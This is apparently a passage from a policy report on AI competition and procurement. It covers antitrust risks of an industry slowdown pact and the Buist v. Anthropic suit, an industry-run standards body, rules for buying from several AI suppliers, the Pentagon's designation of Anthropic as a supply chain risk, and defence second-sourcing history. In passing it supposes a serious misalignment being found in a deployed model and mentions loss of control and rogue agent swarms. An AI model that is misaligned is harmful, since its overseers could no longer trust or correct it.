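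Amodei knew about the legal problem. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not cover a coordinated slowdown, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would. In much of the dispute that followed, people were responding to different requests.

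FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted in a legal analysis on Mondaq. He suspected that the leading developers wanted rules that newcomers could not afford, along with permission not to compete with each other. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that the law did not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a specific concern.

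Woodward mentioned a 2014 policy statement as a possible model. In it, the two agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as long as they did not share information about prices, output or business plans. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance of this kind for AI. The comparison works well for reports of dangerous model behaviour or ways around safeguards, but not for release dates or the pace of development, which are the sort of business plans that the 2014 statement excluded.

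OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company did not think it needed an antitrust waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg's source said the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. The exemption would not change how antitrust law treats agreements to slow AI development.

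The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts in November whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One feared a repeat of past cases in which many industries had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

The officials are probably right that nobody needs an exemption to report a dangerous model behaviour to a competitor. But agency guidance binds only the agency, and private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against reporting the behaviour even if the agencies approved. This is the best argument for a narrow exemption, but it doesn't support a broad one.

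### Buist v. Anthropic

Within a week, on September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, so that paying customers get less for their money. They seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of all paid subscribers in the country. No court had certified that class by October 3 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

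The plaintiffs have no leaked documents and built their case from public statements, according to The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the favourable replies from rival executives as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would not wait for an exemption, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the talks had been going on for weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for an exemption shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim that the safety worries are fake.

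The companies have several possible defences. American law lets competitors jointly ask the government for an exemption, so the request alone cannot be an offence. The public replies were also vague, and none named a limit or a date. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, thought that research itself would probably not slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Courts generally want more proof of an agreement than rivals voicing similar opinions and then behaving alike, and any company may decide on its own to slow down. Bloomberg also understood the private talks to be about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. The plaintiffs would need evidence from those talks, and they would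 have to show how much better a subscription would have been without an agreement.

If there were a real agreement, much would depend on how the judge classified it. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, without asking about their effects. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that a promise to slow development together could fall in the first group, and that joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different. A law on joint research applies the rule of reason to such projects and limits the companies' liability to single rather than triple damages if they notify the government in advance.

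A bolder defence is that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe is lawful however it is worded. The argument is that antitrust law exists to serve customers, who gain nothing from a race that ends in disaster. No company can safely slow down alone if its rivals will take its place, so an agreement may also be the only way to offer a safe product.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that cheap work would produce dangerous buildings. The justices held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and left that judgment to Congress. The Buist plaintiffs take the same position. One of the Chamber's experts cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all. A defender could reply that the buyer of a building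 can check an engineer's work, whereas a rogue swarm of agents would harm people who never bought anything. That is a good argument for changing the law, but a trial judge would find it hard to accept under current law.

Enforcers have also punished agreements to slow a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though all three had the technology to do better. The case shows that companies can use agreements on technical development to hold back safety as well as capability. It also shows the one place where antitrust law does protect technical variety, since the carmakers had made their cars more alike by agreeing on the size of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid.

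A slowdown pact could increase or reduce diversity. A common cap on training computing would make it cheaper to stay near the frontier, so more developers might manage it. An agreement on how to structure training runs would have the leaders following the same recipe, which would raise b while n stayed the same. Either kind of pact would also preserve the current ranking of developers to some extent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

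*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not have to agree with one another, and the Sherman Act problem would largely disappear. Ferguson's worry about moats would remain, because an expensive rule keeps newcomers out regardless of who writes it.

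### A standards body run by the leaders

The three leading developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are meanwhile building a joint body. In a July essay, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded American organisation, overseen by the government, that would test advanced models before release. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that the essay prompted talks between the three, which began before Amodei's appeal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. By late September the three were planning to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) gives the planned name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

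Hassabis modeled his proposal on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and this supervision is a large part of why courts have protected some self-regulation in finance from antitrust suits. A body without such a supervisor would not have this protection. It could still set standards lawfully, as many industries do, if it limited its rules to what safety requires and let outsiders take part.

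The founders could reduce diversity by writing tests that suit their own kind of model. Something similar happened in the early 1980s, when a private association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its widely used safety code. An American steel pipe producer and its allies packed the association's annual meeting with new members and voted the proposal down. The plastic manufacturer sued under the Sherman Act, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel producer's conduct as immune from antitrust liability. A neolab whose unusual architecture failed a test written for transformers could bring the same kind of claim, though it would need enough money to survive until the verdict.

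## Can governments buy diversity by requiring several AI suppliers?

Antitrust law applies to companies when they merge, invest in one another or make agreements. A government can also influence AI developers as a customer. If it buys from several of them, its own offices will not all depend on one model, and its money may help some of those developers survive.

Government contracts are small by frontier standards. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in all. The maximum value of one contract is about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer, estimates that the federal government spends roughly $20 billion a year on commercial software. If the three leading developers split all of it equally, each would get about $6.7 billion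 a year, or about five weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

American purchasing can therefore change which models the government runs, but it can hardly change the number of leading developers. It could matter much more to a neolab such as Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026. A contract on the Pentagon's scale would have more than doubled that amount.

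### Chatbots for a dollar

Most civilian federal employees get their AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies. In August 2025, under its OneGov programme, GSA arranged for every executive-branch agency to have ChatGPT or Claude for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. By May 2026, it had counted 3.4 million users with access, across more than 120 agency orders. Garland points out that this number somewhat exceeds the estimated size of the federal workforce, so GSA may be counting some people once for each product.

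This arrangement is diverse on paper, since an agency can hold all three products for a few dollars, but it may not stay diverse when prices rise. Garland compares the offers with Microsoft's position in government, where agencies renew contracts year after year with little competition. In April 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs agreed to pay Microsoft $4.65 billion, or $930 million a year. The AI companies will eventually have to charge enough to cover their costs. The consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry needs $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing it is building, about twice what the world now spends on business software.

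An agency that tried all three products while prices were low would be in a good position to bargain, unlike one that let its staff settle on a single product.

### Why chat access makes switching harder

The OneGov offers cover the chat window that employees type into, but generally not the application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's own software send requests to a model and receive the answers. With API access to three models, an agency can write a program that sends each staff request to any of the three and moves all the work to another model if one fails or becomes too expensive. The agency can also give the same thousand cases to all three and see how often they make the same mistake.

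If an agency buys only chat access, its staff's saved conversations, instructions and habits are all tied to one company's product. To switch suppliers, it has to retrain people, whereas with another kind of access it might only have to change a setting.

Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, protested to the Government Accountability Office that the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". He had a commercial interest because he had founded a company that sells agencies access to many models through one service. The office dismissed his protests in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without considering his argument.

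Garland thinks API access would solve only the easiest part of the problem. Agencies also fine-tune models on their own cases and build search indexes from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent documents. A closed model fine-tuned on one company's platform will not run on another's, and one model's embeddings don't work with a different model. He also guesses that employees will grow attached to chatbots that developers have tuned to please them.

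His account is a little too bleak. An agency that has kept its documents can have a new model index them again, and one that has kept its training examples can use them to fine-tune a replacement. Switching takes time and money, but the agency keeps some of what it has built. An agency that fine-tunes an open-weight model can also move the result to another host. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, made this point in a July letter described in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

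### What the purchasing rules require

None of the main American rules sets a minimum number of AI suppliers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually cited as M-25-22, is the rule that deals most directly with lock-in. It requires agencies to include contract terms that make it easier to switch suppliers, such as the right to move data and models elsewhere, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent pricing. Agencies may also favour bidders that offer well-documented APIs and avoid minimum spending requirements or exclusive discounts. The memo applies to purchases that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, a few weeks after GSA struck the dollar deals.

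M-25-22 does not cover intelligence agencies or AI used in national security systems. President Trump addressed those in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5. In it, he blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the best models "from multiple vendors". He does not specify how many vendors or guarantee any of them a share of the work, so a department could comply by signing several contracts and using one model for nearly everything.

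Other parts of NSPM-11 encourage uniformity. Agencies are to share their customised AI where possible and set up joint exchanges for data and models. Sharing saves money, but an agency that can borrow a model another agency has already tested has less reason to try a different one. NSPM-11 also bars companies from materially modifying a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching something off during a war, but it could also delay a developer in fixing a dangerous flaw.

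GSA's own contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product built around one, that will handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists data portability, notice of model changes and planning for the end of a contract among the subjects the clause covers. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers must also provide summaries of a model's recorded steps through an API. But an API can deliver those records without accepting new requests, so the clause may not fix the gap in the OneGov offers.

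Both M-25-22 and the GSA clause also push agencies toward American systems. There are good security reasons for this, but it limits the available lineages to those of the seven or so American developers and any that neolabs add. The GSA clause relaxes its foreign-control rules for fully open models, whose makers publish their data and code. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that models with only their weights published do not get this exception.

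### Rules about what models tell people

A large buyer can also specify how a model should answer. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) turned the principles into contract terms. An agency can terminate a contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

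Such rules could make models more alike if every developer trained its model to pass the same government test. So far, nobody has enforced the rules that strictly. Hickok (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, objected that the budget office lets vendors evaluate their own models. In its final clause, GSA asks suppliers only for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and it dropped the draft's ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". But GSA kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", which it does not define, and to suspend a model at any time.

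Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the resulting clause a better balance but warned that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". The effect on misalignment is probably small either way, because developers would meet the tests by adjusting answers late in training, which would leave most of what a model acquired in pretraining unchanged.

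### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, but under its $200 million contract Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after the two sides failed to agree, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

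Hegseth made this formal on March 3 by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label officials had typically reserved for foreign threats. He used two laws, mainly the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

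Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California threw out the designation made under the other law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out.

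On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the 2018 act. That law also covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. His test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

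According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling by mid-November, but the designation was still in force. It covers Pentagon work and does not bar civilian agencies from using Claude.

Time is the clearest measure of how hard the change was. The Pentagon already had contracts with three other frontier developers in March, yet it allowed six months to remove Claude. It did not announce agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks until May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Contractors had to look for Claude in products they had bought as well as in their own tools.

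Agencies may also have to pay much of the cost of removing a supplier. Under the GSA clause, a contractor that loses an order through its own fault owes at most 25% of the order's value toward removing its model, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order.

### A case for several suppliers, and a warning about buyers

The dispute supports the case for several suppliers, and the White House has cited it for that purpose. If the Pentagon had discovered a serious misalignment in Claude when no other model was ready on its classified networks, it would have had to do without AI there or keep running a model it distrusted. Contracts with four developers would not have helped much, because a supplier is a real alternative only once its model has passed security checks and people are using it.

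The Pentagon removed Anthropic because its model differed from what the Pentagon wanted. If a buyer expels every supplier whose model refuses something the others allow, it can have eight suppliers whose models all behave the same way.

The appeals court has made this easier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of every developer that maintains a model for the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies,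 with waivers of at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). GSA briefly tried to extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian purchases. Its March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026).

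Differences in what models refuse have some safety value. If an officer gives an illegal order or an intruder takes over an account, a model that refuses may stop the harm where others would obey. If every supplier has had to remove the same refusals, a single bad instruction works on all of their models, making it a common cause in the joint-failure formula.

The Pentagon can seriously reply that elected officials and the commanders under them are accountable for military decisions, while a private company is not, and that commanders cannot plan operations around a tool that might refuse partway through. These are good reasons to want some suppliers without such restrictions, but weaker reasons to want every supplier to be that way, because the Pentagon could have kept Claude for the work Anthropic accepted and given the disputed tasks to another supplier.

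Anthropic could afford to give up a $200 million contract, but a neolab with one large government contract and no other revenue would find it much harder to refuse the government's demands. Government purchasing is therefore most likely to wipe out differences among small developers, which are also the ones it could most help to survive.

### Designing a multi-supplier rule

A rule requiring two AI suppliers can help only if it applies to each important function, such as screening tax returns or planning supply convoys, and the agency has tested the second model on that function. A requirement for two suppliers across the whole government would change nothing, since OneGov already offers three. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, proposes stricter diversity requirements for national security, courts and essential infrastructure than for routine uses. That seems right, because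 every extra model needs its own security approval and tests.

An agency gets most of the benefit of diversity from two model lineages when some failures have a shared cause. The best reason to keep a third is that the agency would still have two if it lost one.

A rule requiring several suppliers must also specify whether their models work at the same time. prue suggests "ensemble governance", in which officials compare the answers of several models before making an important decision. This catches errors that only one model makes, but Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. If two models can both act by themselves on a sensitive network, a flaw in either can cause a disaster, so it is safer to keep the second in reserve or use it as a checker with no power to act.

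Guaranteeing a second supplier a share of the work keeps it ready to take on more, and defence buyers have long done this for weapons and rockets. If the largest supplier does a share s of the work and leaves, the others must do 1/(1 − s) times as much as before to replace it.

| Split of the work | Growth needed from the rest if the largest leaves |
|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 10 times |
| 70 / 30 | 3.3 times |
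| 50 / 50 | 2 times |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 1.7 times |

On ordinary commercial clouds, a supplier with a 10% share may be able to handle a tenfold increase in government work, because that work is a small part of a leading developer's business. On classified networks, the expansion could take months because the machines and staff need clearance. A 10% share still has some value there, because it keeps the approvals current and gives staff practice with the second model.

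A guaranteed share would also protect a supplier that disagrees with its customer, but only if the customer cannot cancel the share at will. Congress could let an agency withdraw a share for poor performance, a security breach or a proven flaw, but not over a restriction the supplier has published when another supplier can do the restricted task. Someone outside the agency would have to judge disputes. Under the 2018 act, Hegseth himself made the required finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

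Portability is the cheapest part of such a rule. An agency needs API access, its own copies of documents and fine-tuning examples, and tests that it wrote itself. M-25-22 already tells agencies to evaluate models on data that the supplier cannot see, and agencies could use the same tests to check whether a replacement is good enough. Garland is right that no standard exists for moving a whole AI system between suppliers, but a common format would help a lot with simple requests. Email has had one since 1982, and very different mail systems still use it to exchange messages, so a shared interface need not make models alike. Shared tests might make them more alike if agencies rejected any replacement whose answers differed from the old model's.

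The rule must also define a supplier. Agencies often buy AI through resellers, or inside larger products from software integrators, so a department could hold contracts with five companies that all run the same OpenAI model. A sensible rule would count those contracts as one supplier for safety purposes. It would also count two fine-tuned versions of the same base model as one, though checking which base model a product uses is difficult when developers do not disclose it.

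Agencies already collect some of the information they would need to count suppliers by underlying model. M-26-04 requires them to ask every seller of a language model for documents such as the developer's model card, which summarizes how the model was trained and tested. They must seek similar information when a model comes inside another product. The budget office wanted these documents to check for political bias, but an agency could also use them to see how many of its suppliers sell the same model. The requirement lapses on December 11, 2027, unless the office's director renews it.

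## What does defence procurement show about keeping a second supplier alive?

Like buyers of frontier AI, defence ministries need products that only a few companies can make, so they sometimes pay to keep two or more suppliers of the same kind of product in business, a practice called second sourcing. American auditors have estimated the cost of a second supplier in several cases.

### A second factory or a second design

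Defence buyers use "second supplier" to mean either a company hired to build the first company's design or one paid to design its own product for the same job.

A second factory building the same design protects the buyer against a fire, strike, bankruptcy or price rise at the original maker, but not against a flaw in the design. In the mid-1980s the US Navy hired Pratt & Whitney to build the F404, a General Electric jet engine, from General Electric's drawings. Sullivan (2007) reported in *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, that the companies became somewhat more responsive, but officials told him that the arrangement "provided no design competition".

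A second design can protect against a design flaw if the two designers do not make the same mistake. In the joint-failure formula, a second factory making the same design leaves b at about one for design faults, while a second design lowers it. A second manufacturer sometimes develops its own design, though slowly. AMD made processors to Intel's designs in the 1980s because IBM wanted two sources for its personal computers, and AMD took more than ten years to release a compatible processor of its own design.

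### What splitting the orders costs

A learning curve describes how a manufacturer's unit cost falls with practice, as the number of units it has built grows. On a 90% curve, each doubling of cumulative output reduces the cost of the latest unit to 90% of what it was. The nth unit therefore costs n^(−0.152) times as much as the first, since 2^(−0.152) is 0.9.

Suppose each doubling of output cuts the cost of an engine by 10%, and one firm has built 1,000 engines, of which the thousandth cost $9 million. If two firms had built 500 each, each firm's latest engine would have cost $10 million, or 11% more. Competition would have to cut both firms' costs by 10% just to match a single supplier.

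Unequal splits cost less overall but are harder on the smaller firm.

| Split of cumulative output | Larger firm's latest unit | Smaller firm's latest unit | Average, weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 11% dearer | 11% dearer | 11% dearer |
| 70 / 30 | 6% dearer | 20% dearer | 10% dearer |
| 90 / 10 | 2% dearer | 42% dearer | 6% dearer |

A firm with a tenth of the work cannot match its rival's price, so the buyer has to guarantee its share or pay it more per unit.

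A second design adds the costs of developing it and of supporting two products in the field. Sullivan estimated these costs for the F-35 fighter when the Pentagon was developing two engines for it. With one engine, the rest of the engine programme would cost $53.4 billion in 2002 dollars, including $17.6 billion to buy the engines and $31.6 billion to maintain them. A second engine would add $1.4 billion for development and about $0.1 billion for support. Splitting the orders evenly would add another $3.0 billion (17%) to the price of the engines, and a 70/30 split would add $2.1 billion (12%). These premiums are somewhat above those on a 90% curve.

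In total the second engine would cost $4.5 billion or $3.6 billion more, which is 8% or 7% of the single-engine programme. Competition would have to save a larger share, 12.3% or 10.3%, to pay that back, because the government would spend most of the extra money early and collect the savings over decades, and a dollar saved in 2030 is worth much less than a dollar spent in 2008. Sullivan also assumed no savings during development or in the first five production batches, before real competition began.

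### The F100 and the F110

GAO thought savings of that size were realistic because of an earlier contest, the "Great Engine War" of the 1980s. Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine powered the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* describes the problems that arose after the F100 entered service in 1974. Under some conditions the engine stalled, and the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. This was frightening in the twin-engine F-15 and worse in the single-engine F-16. The F100 also wore out quickly. The Air Force and Pratt & Whitney could not agree on who should pay for repairs, and the Air Force had no other supplier.

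General Electric had lost the contests to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it used its own money to adapt an engine it had designed for the B-1 bomber, hoping to get back into the fighter market. The Air Force began funding the work in 1979, partly to frighten Pratt & Whitney, which resisted and then improved its F100 engine. The two companies competed for production orders in 1983, and the Air Force received the first of the new engines in 1986, seven years after it started paying for the alternative.

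The Air Force gave General Electric the F-16 engines and Pratt & Whitney the F-15 engines for fiscal 1985, according to GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984). GAO found that this cost more than giving all the work to either company. The Air Force said the extra cost would bring savings in later rounds, more responsive contractors, more wartime capacity and protection if one factory stopped. By fiscal 1987 General Electric had won orders for 517 engines and Pratt & Whitney for 358, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force*.

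Sullivan estimated the savings over the first four years at nearly 30% on buying the engines, about 16% on running them and about 21% over their whole life. These figures compare costs with the Air Force's earlier estimate, not with what a single supplier would have charged, and the lifetime savings are partly forecast. Pratt & Whitney had also been an unresponsive monopolist, so there was a lot to gain from competition.

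Camm attributes the success partly to low technical risk, since both companies were altering engines they already had. The Air Force could also move orders from one to the other. Warranties made each company reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. Participants told Camm that the warranties had not changed the designs, but they did help the Air Force choose.

The contest also produced different engines. General Electric had started from a bomber engine and Pratt & Whitney from the F100, and they fixed the stalling in different ways.

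### The F-35's second engine

The Pentagon set out in 1996 to repeat this with the F-35. Pratt & Whitney developed the F135 engine, General Electric and Rolls-Royce jointly developed the F136, and either engine would fit any version of the aircraft. By March 2007 the government had put about $1.4 billion into the F136. The Pentagon had by then stopped requesting funds for it, but Congress kept adding the money back. In April 2011 the Pentagon terminated the contract, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011).

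The financial case was close. A detailed Pentagon analysis in 2007 slightly favoured one engine, and a limited update in 2009 slightly favoured two. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics* counted one review in favour of the second engine, from GAO, and two against, from the Pentagon's cost analysts and the Institute for Defense Analyses. By 2010 GAO had raised its estimate of the extra investment to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion, and put the break-even point at savings of 10.1% to 12.6%. The deciding factor was a projection that the second engine, the F136, would need $2.9 billion by 2016, which defence officials called unaffordable. GAO thought the projection imprecise, and the Pentagon never redid the full comparison.

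Safety was a small part of this argument. Pentagon advisory groups that reviewed the second engine in 1998 and 2002 rated its effect on cost as marginal, but valued it for keeping aircraft ready to fly and for preserving a second company able to build fighter engines. Sullivan warned that almost the whole American fighter fleet could come to depend on similar engine cores from one company, because the F135 is derived from the engine in the F-22. In AI terms, the two engines belong to one lineage. He also noted that problems serious enough to ground a whole fleet had become unlikely in modern aircraft.

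On June 23, 2014, an F-35's engine caught fire on a runway in Florida. The military grounded the fleet on July 3 (Garamone, 2014, *DOD official discusses F-35 at Farnborough Air Show*). Investigators traced the fire to a failed rotor in the engine's fan (Air Education and Training Command, *F-35 Accident Investigation Complete*). Restrictions on the test aircraft slowed flight testing until November.

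A second engine, the F136, would have made little difference when the fire happened in 2014. Under the Pentagon's 2010 plan, the two companies would have begun four years of non-competitive production in fiscal 2013, so hardly any aircraft would have had an F136 by then. The protection would have grown as F136s entered the fleet, and it would matter most now, when many air forces depend on the F-35. The 2011 decision to cancel the engine saved money in the next few budgets but left a risk whose cost nobody could estimate.

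### Two rockets

The United States has put second sourcing into law for military satellite launches. The U.S. Code's *Policy regarding assured access to space* makes it national policy to be able to launch national security satellites whenever the country needs them, "to the maximum extent practicable". The president must at least provide money and guidance to sustain two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, that can carry any such satellite. The policy does not mention whether the vehicles must come from separate companies or use separate parts.

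The military's launch programme started with Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch*. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA), which left the government with two families of rocket but only one seller. Competition returned in 2015, when the Air Force approved SpaceX's Falcon 9, a rocket that NASA had supported in its early years with a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo. SpaceX lost one Falcon 9 in 2015 and another in 2016, and stopped flying for several months each time, while ULA's rockets kept launching.

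The roles reversed in 2026, after ULA had replaced its older rockets with Vulcan. On February 12, a booster nozzle failed during Vulcan's fourth flight. A nozzle had also failed on the second flight. The payloads on both flights reached orbit, but the Space Force stopped using Vulcan for national security missions until ULA could explain the fault (Dinner (2026), in *US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket*). Vulcan had a backlog of 25 Defense Department missions, some already late, as Tribou reported in *Space Force won't launch Vulcan rockets until booster problem solved*.

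In October the Space Force moved six of these missions to SpaceX. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* explains that these were trades in which SpaceX took urgent launches and ULA will get later ones once Vulcan is fit to fly. The Space Force met its immediate need without taking away the work that keeps its second supplier going. An agency that has to withdraw an AI model for repair could likewise give urgent work to another developer and later work to the original one.

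On November 15, ULA's Vulcan rocket failed on its fifth flight, destroying 40 of Amazon's internet satellites. CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* reports that it was the first outright loss in ULA's 20 years. Blue Origin, the expected third supplier, was already grounded because its New Glenn rocket had exploded on the launch pad in May. *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Blue Origin hopes to fly again in January, and that New Glenn needs more flights before it can carry national security missions. That left SpaceX as the only supplier without a grounded rocket.

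Vulcan and New Glenn also share an engine, Blue Origin's BE-4, and a faulty BE-4 valve caused the May explosion. The Vulcan lost in November had BE-4s that Blue Origin had already repaired, and ULA's early finding was that too little fuel reached the engines, not that the engines were at fault. Another BE-4 defect could still ground both rockets. Amazon has spread its satellites over 99 launches on four kinds of rocket, but 62 of those are on Vulcan or New Glenn.

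Launch buyers cannot get a replacement quickly. After the earlier nozzle failure, ULA needed more than six months to get Vulcan certified. Novelly cites findings by the research firm Quilty Space that established rocket makers typically missed their first launch dates by two to four years and that new providers average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years. Quilty expects a shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030.

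### From 51 prime contractors to five

In the 1990s, as defence spending fell after the Cold War, the Pentagon instead encouraged its suppliers to merge. At a 1993 Pentagon dinner that the industry later named the "Last Supper", Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of the large contractors that the budget would not support them all. The Pentagon also let merged companies charge some of their reorganisation costs to defence contracts if the merger was expected to produce savings.

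Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Raytheon bought Hughes's defence business the same year. Hughes had designed the AMRAAM air-to-air missile and Raytheon had been its second source, so the deal left the Pentagon with one maker of the missile.

The Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, finally objected when Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman. It sued in March 1998, and Lockheed Martin abandoned the purchase in July. In 2015 Northrop beat a joint Boeing and Lockheed Martin team for the contract to build the B-21 bomber. Without the lawsuit, that contest would probably have had only one bidder.

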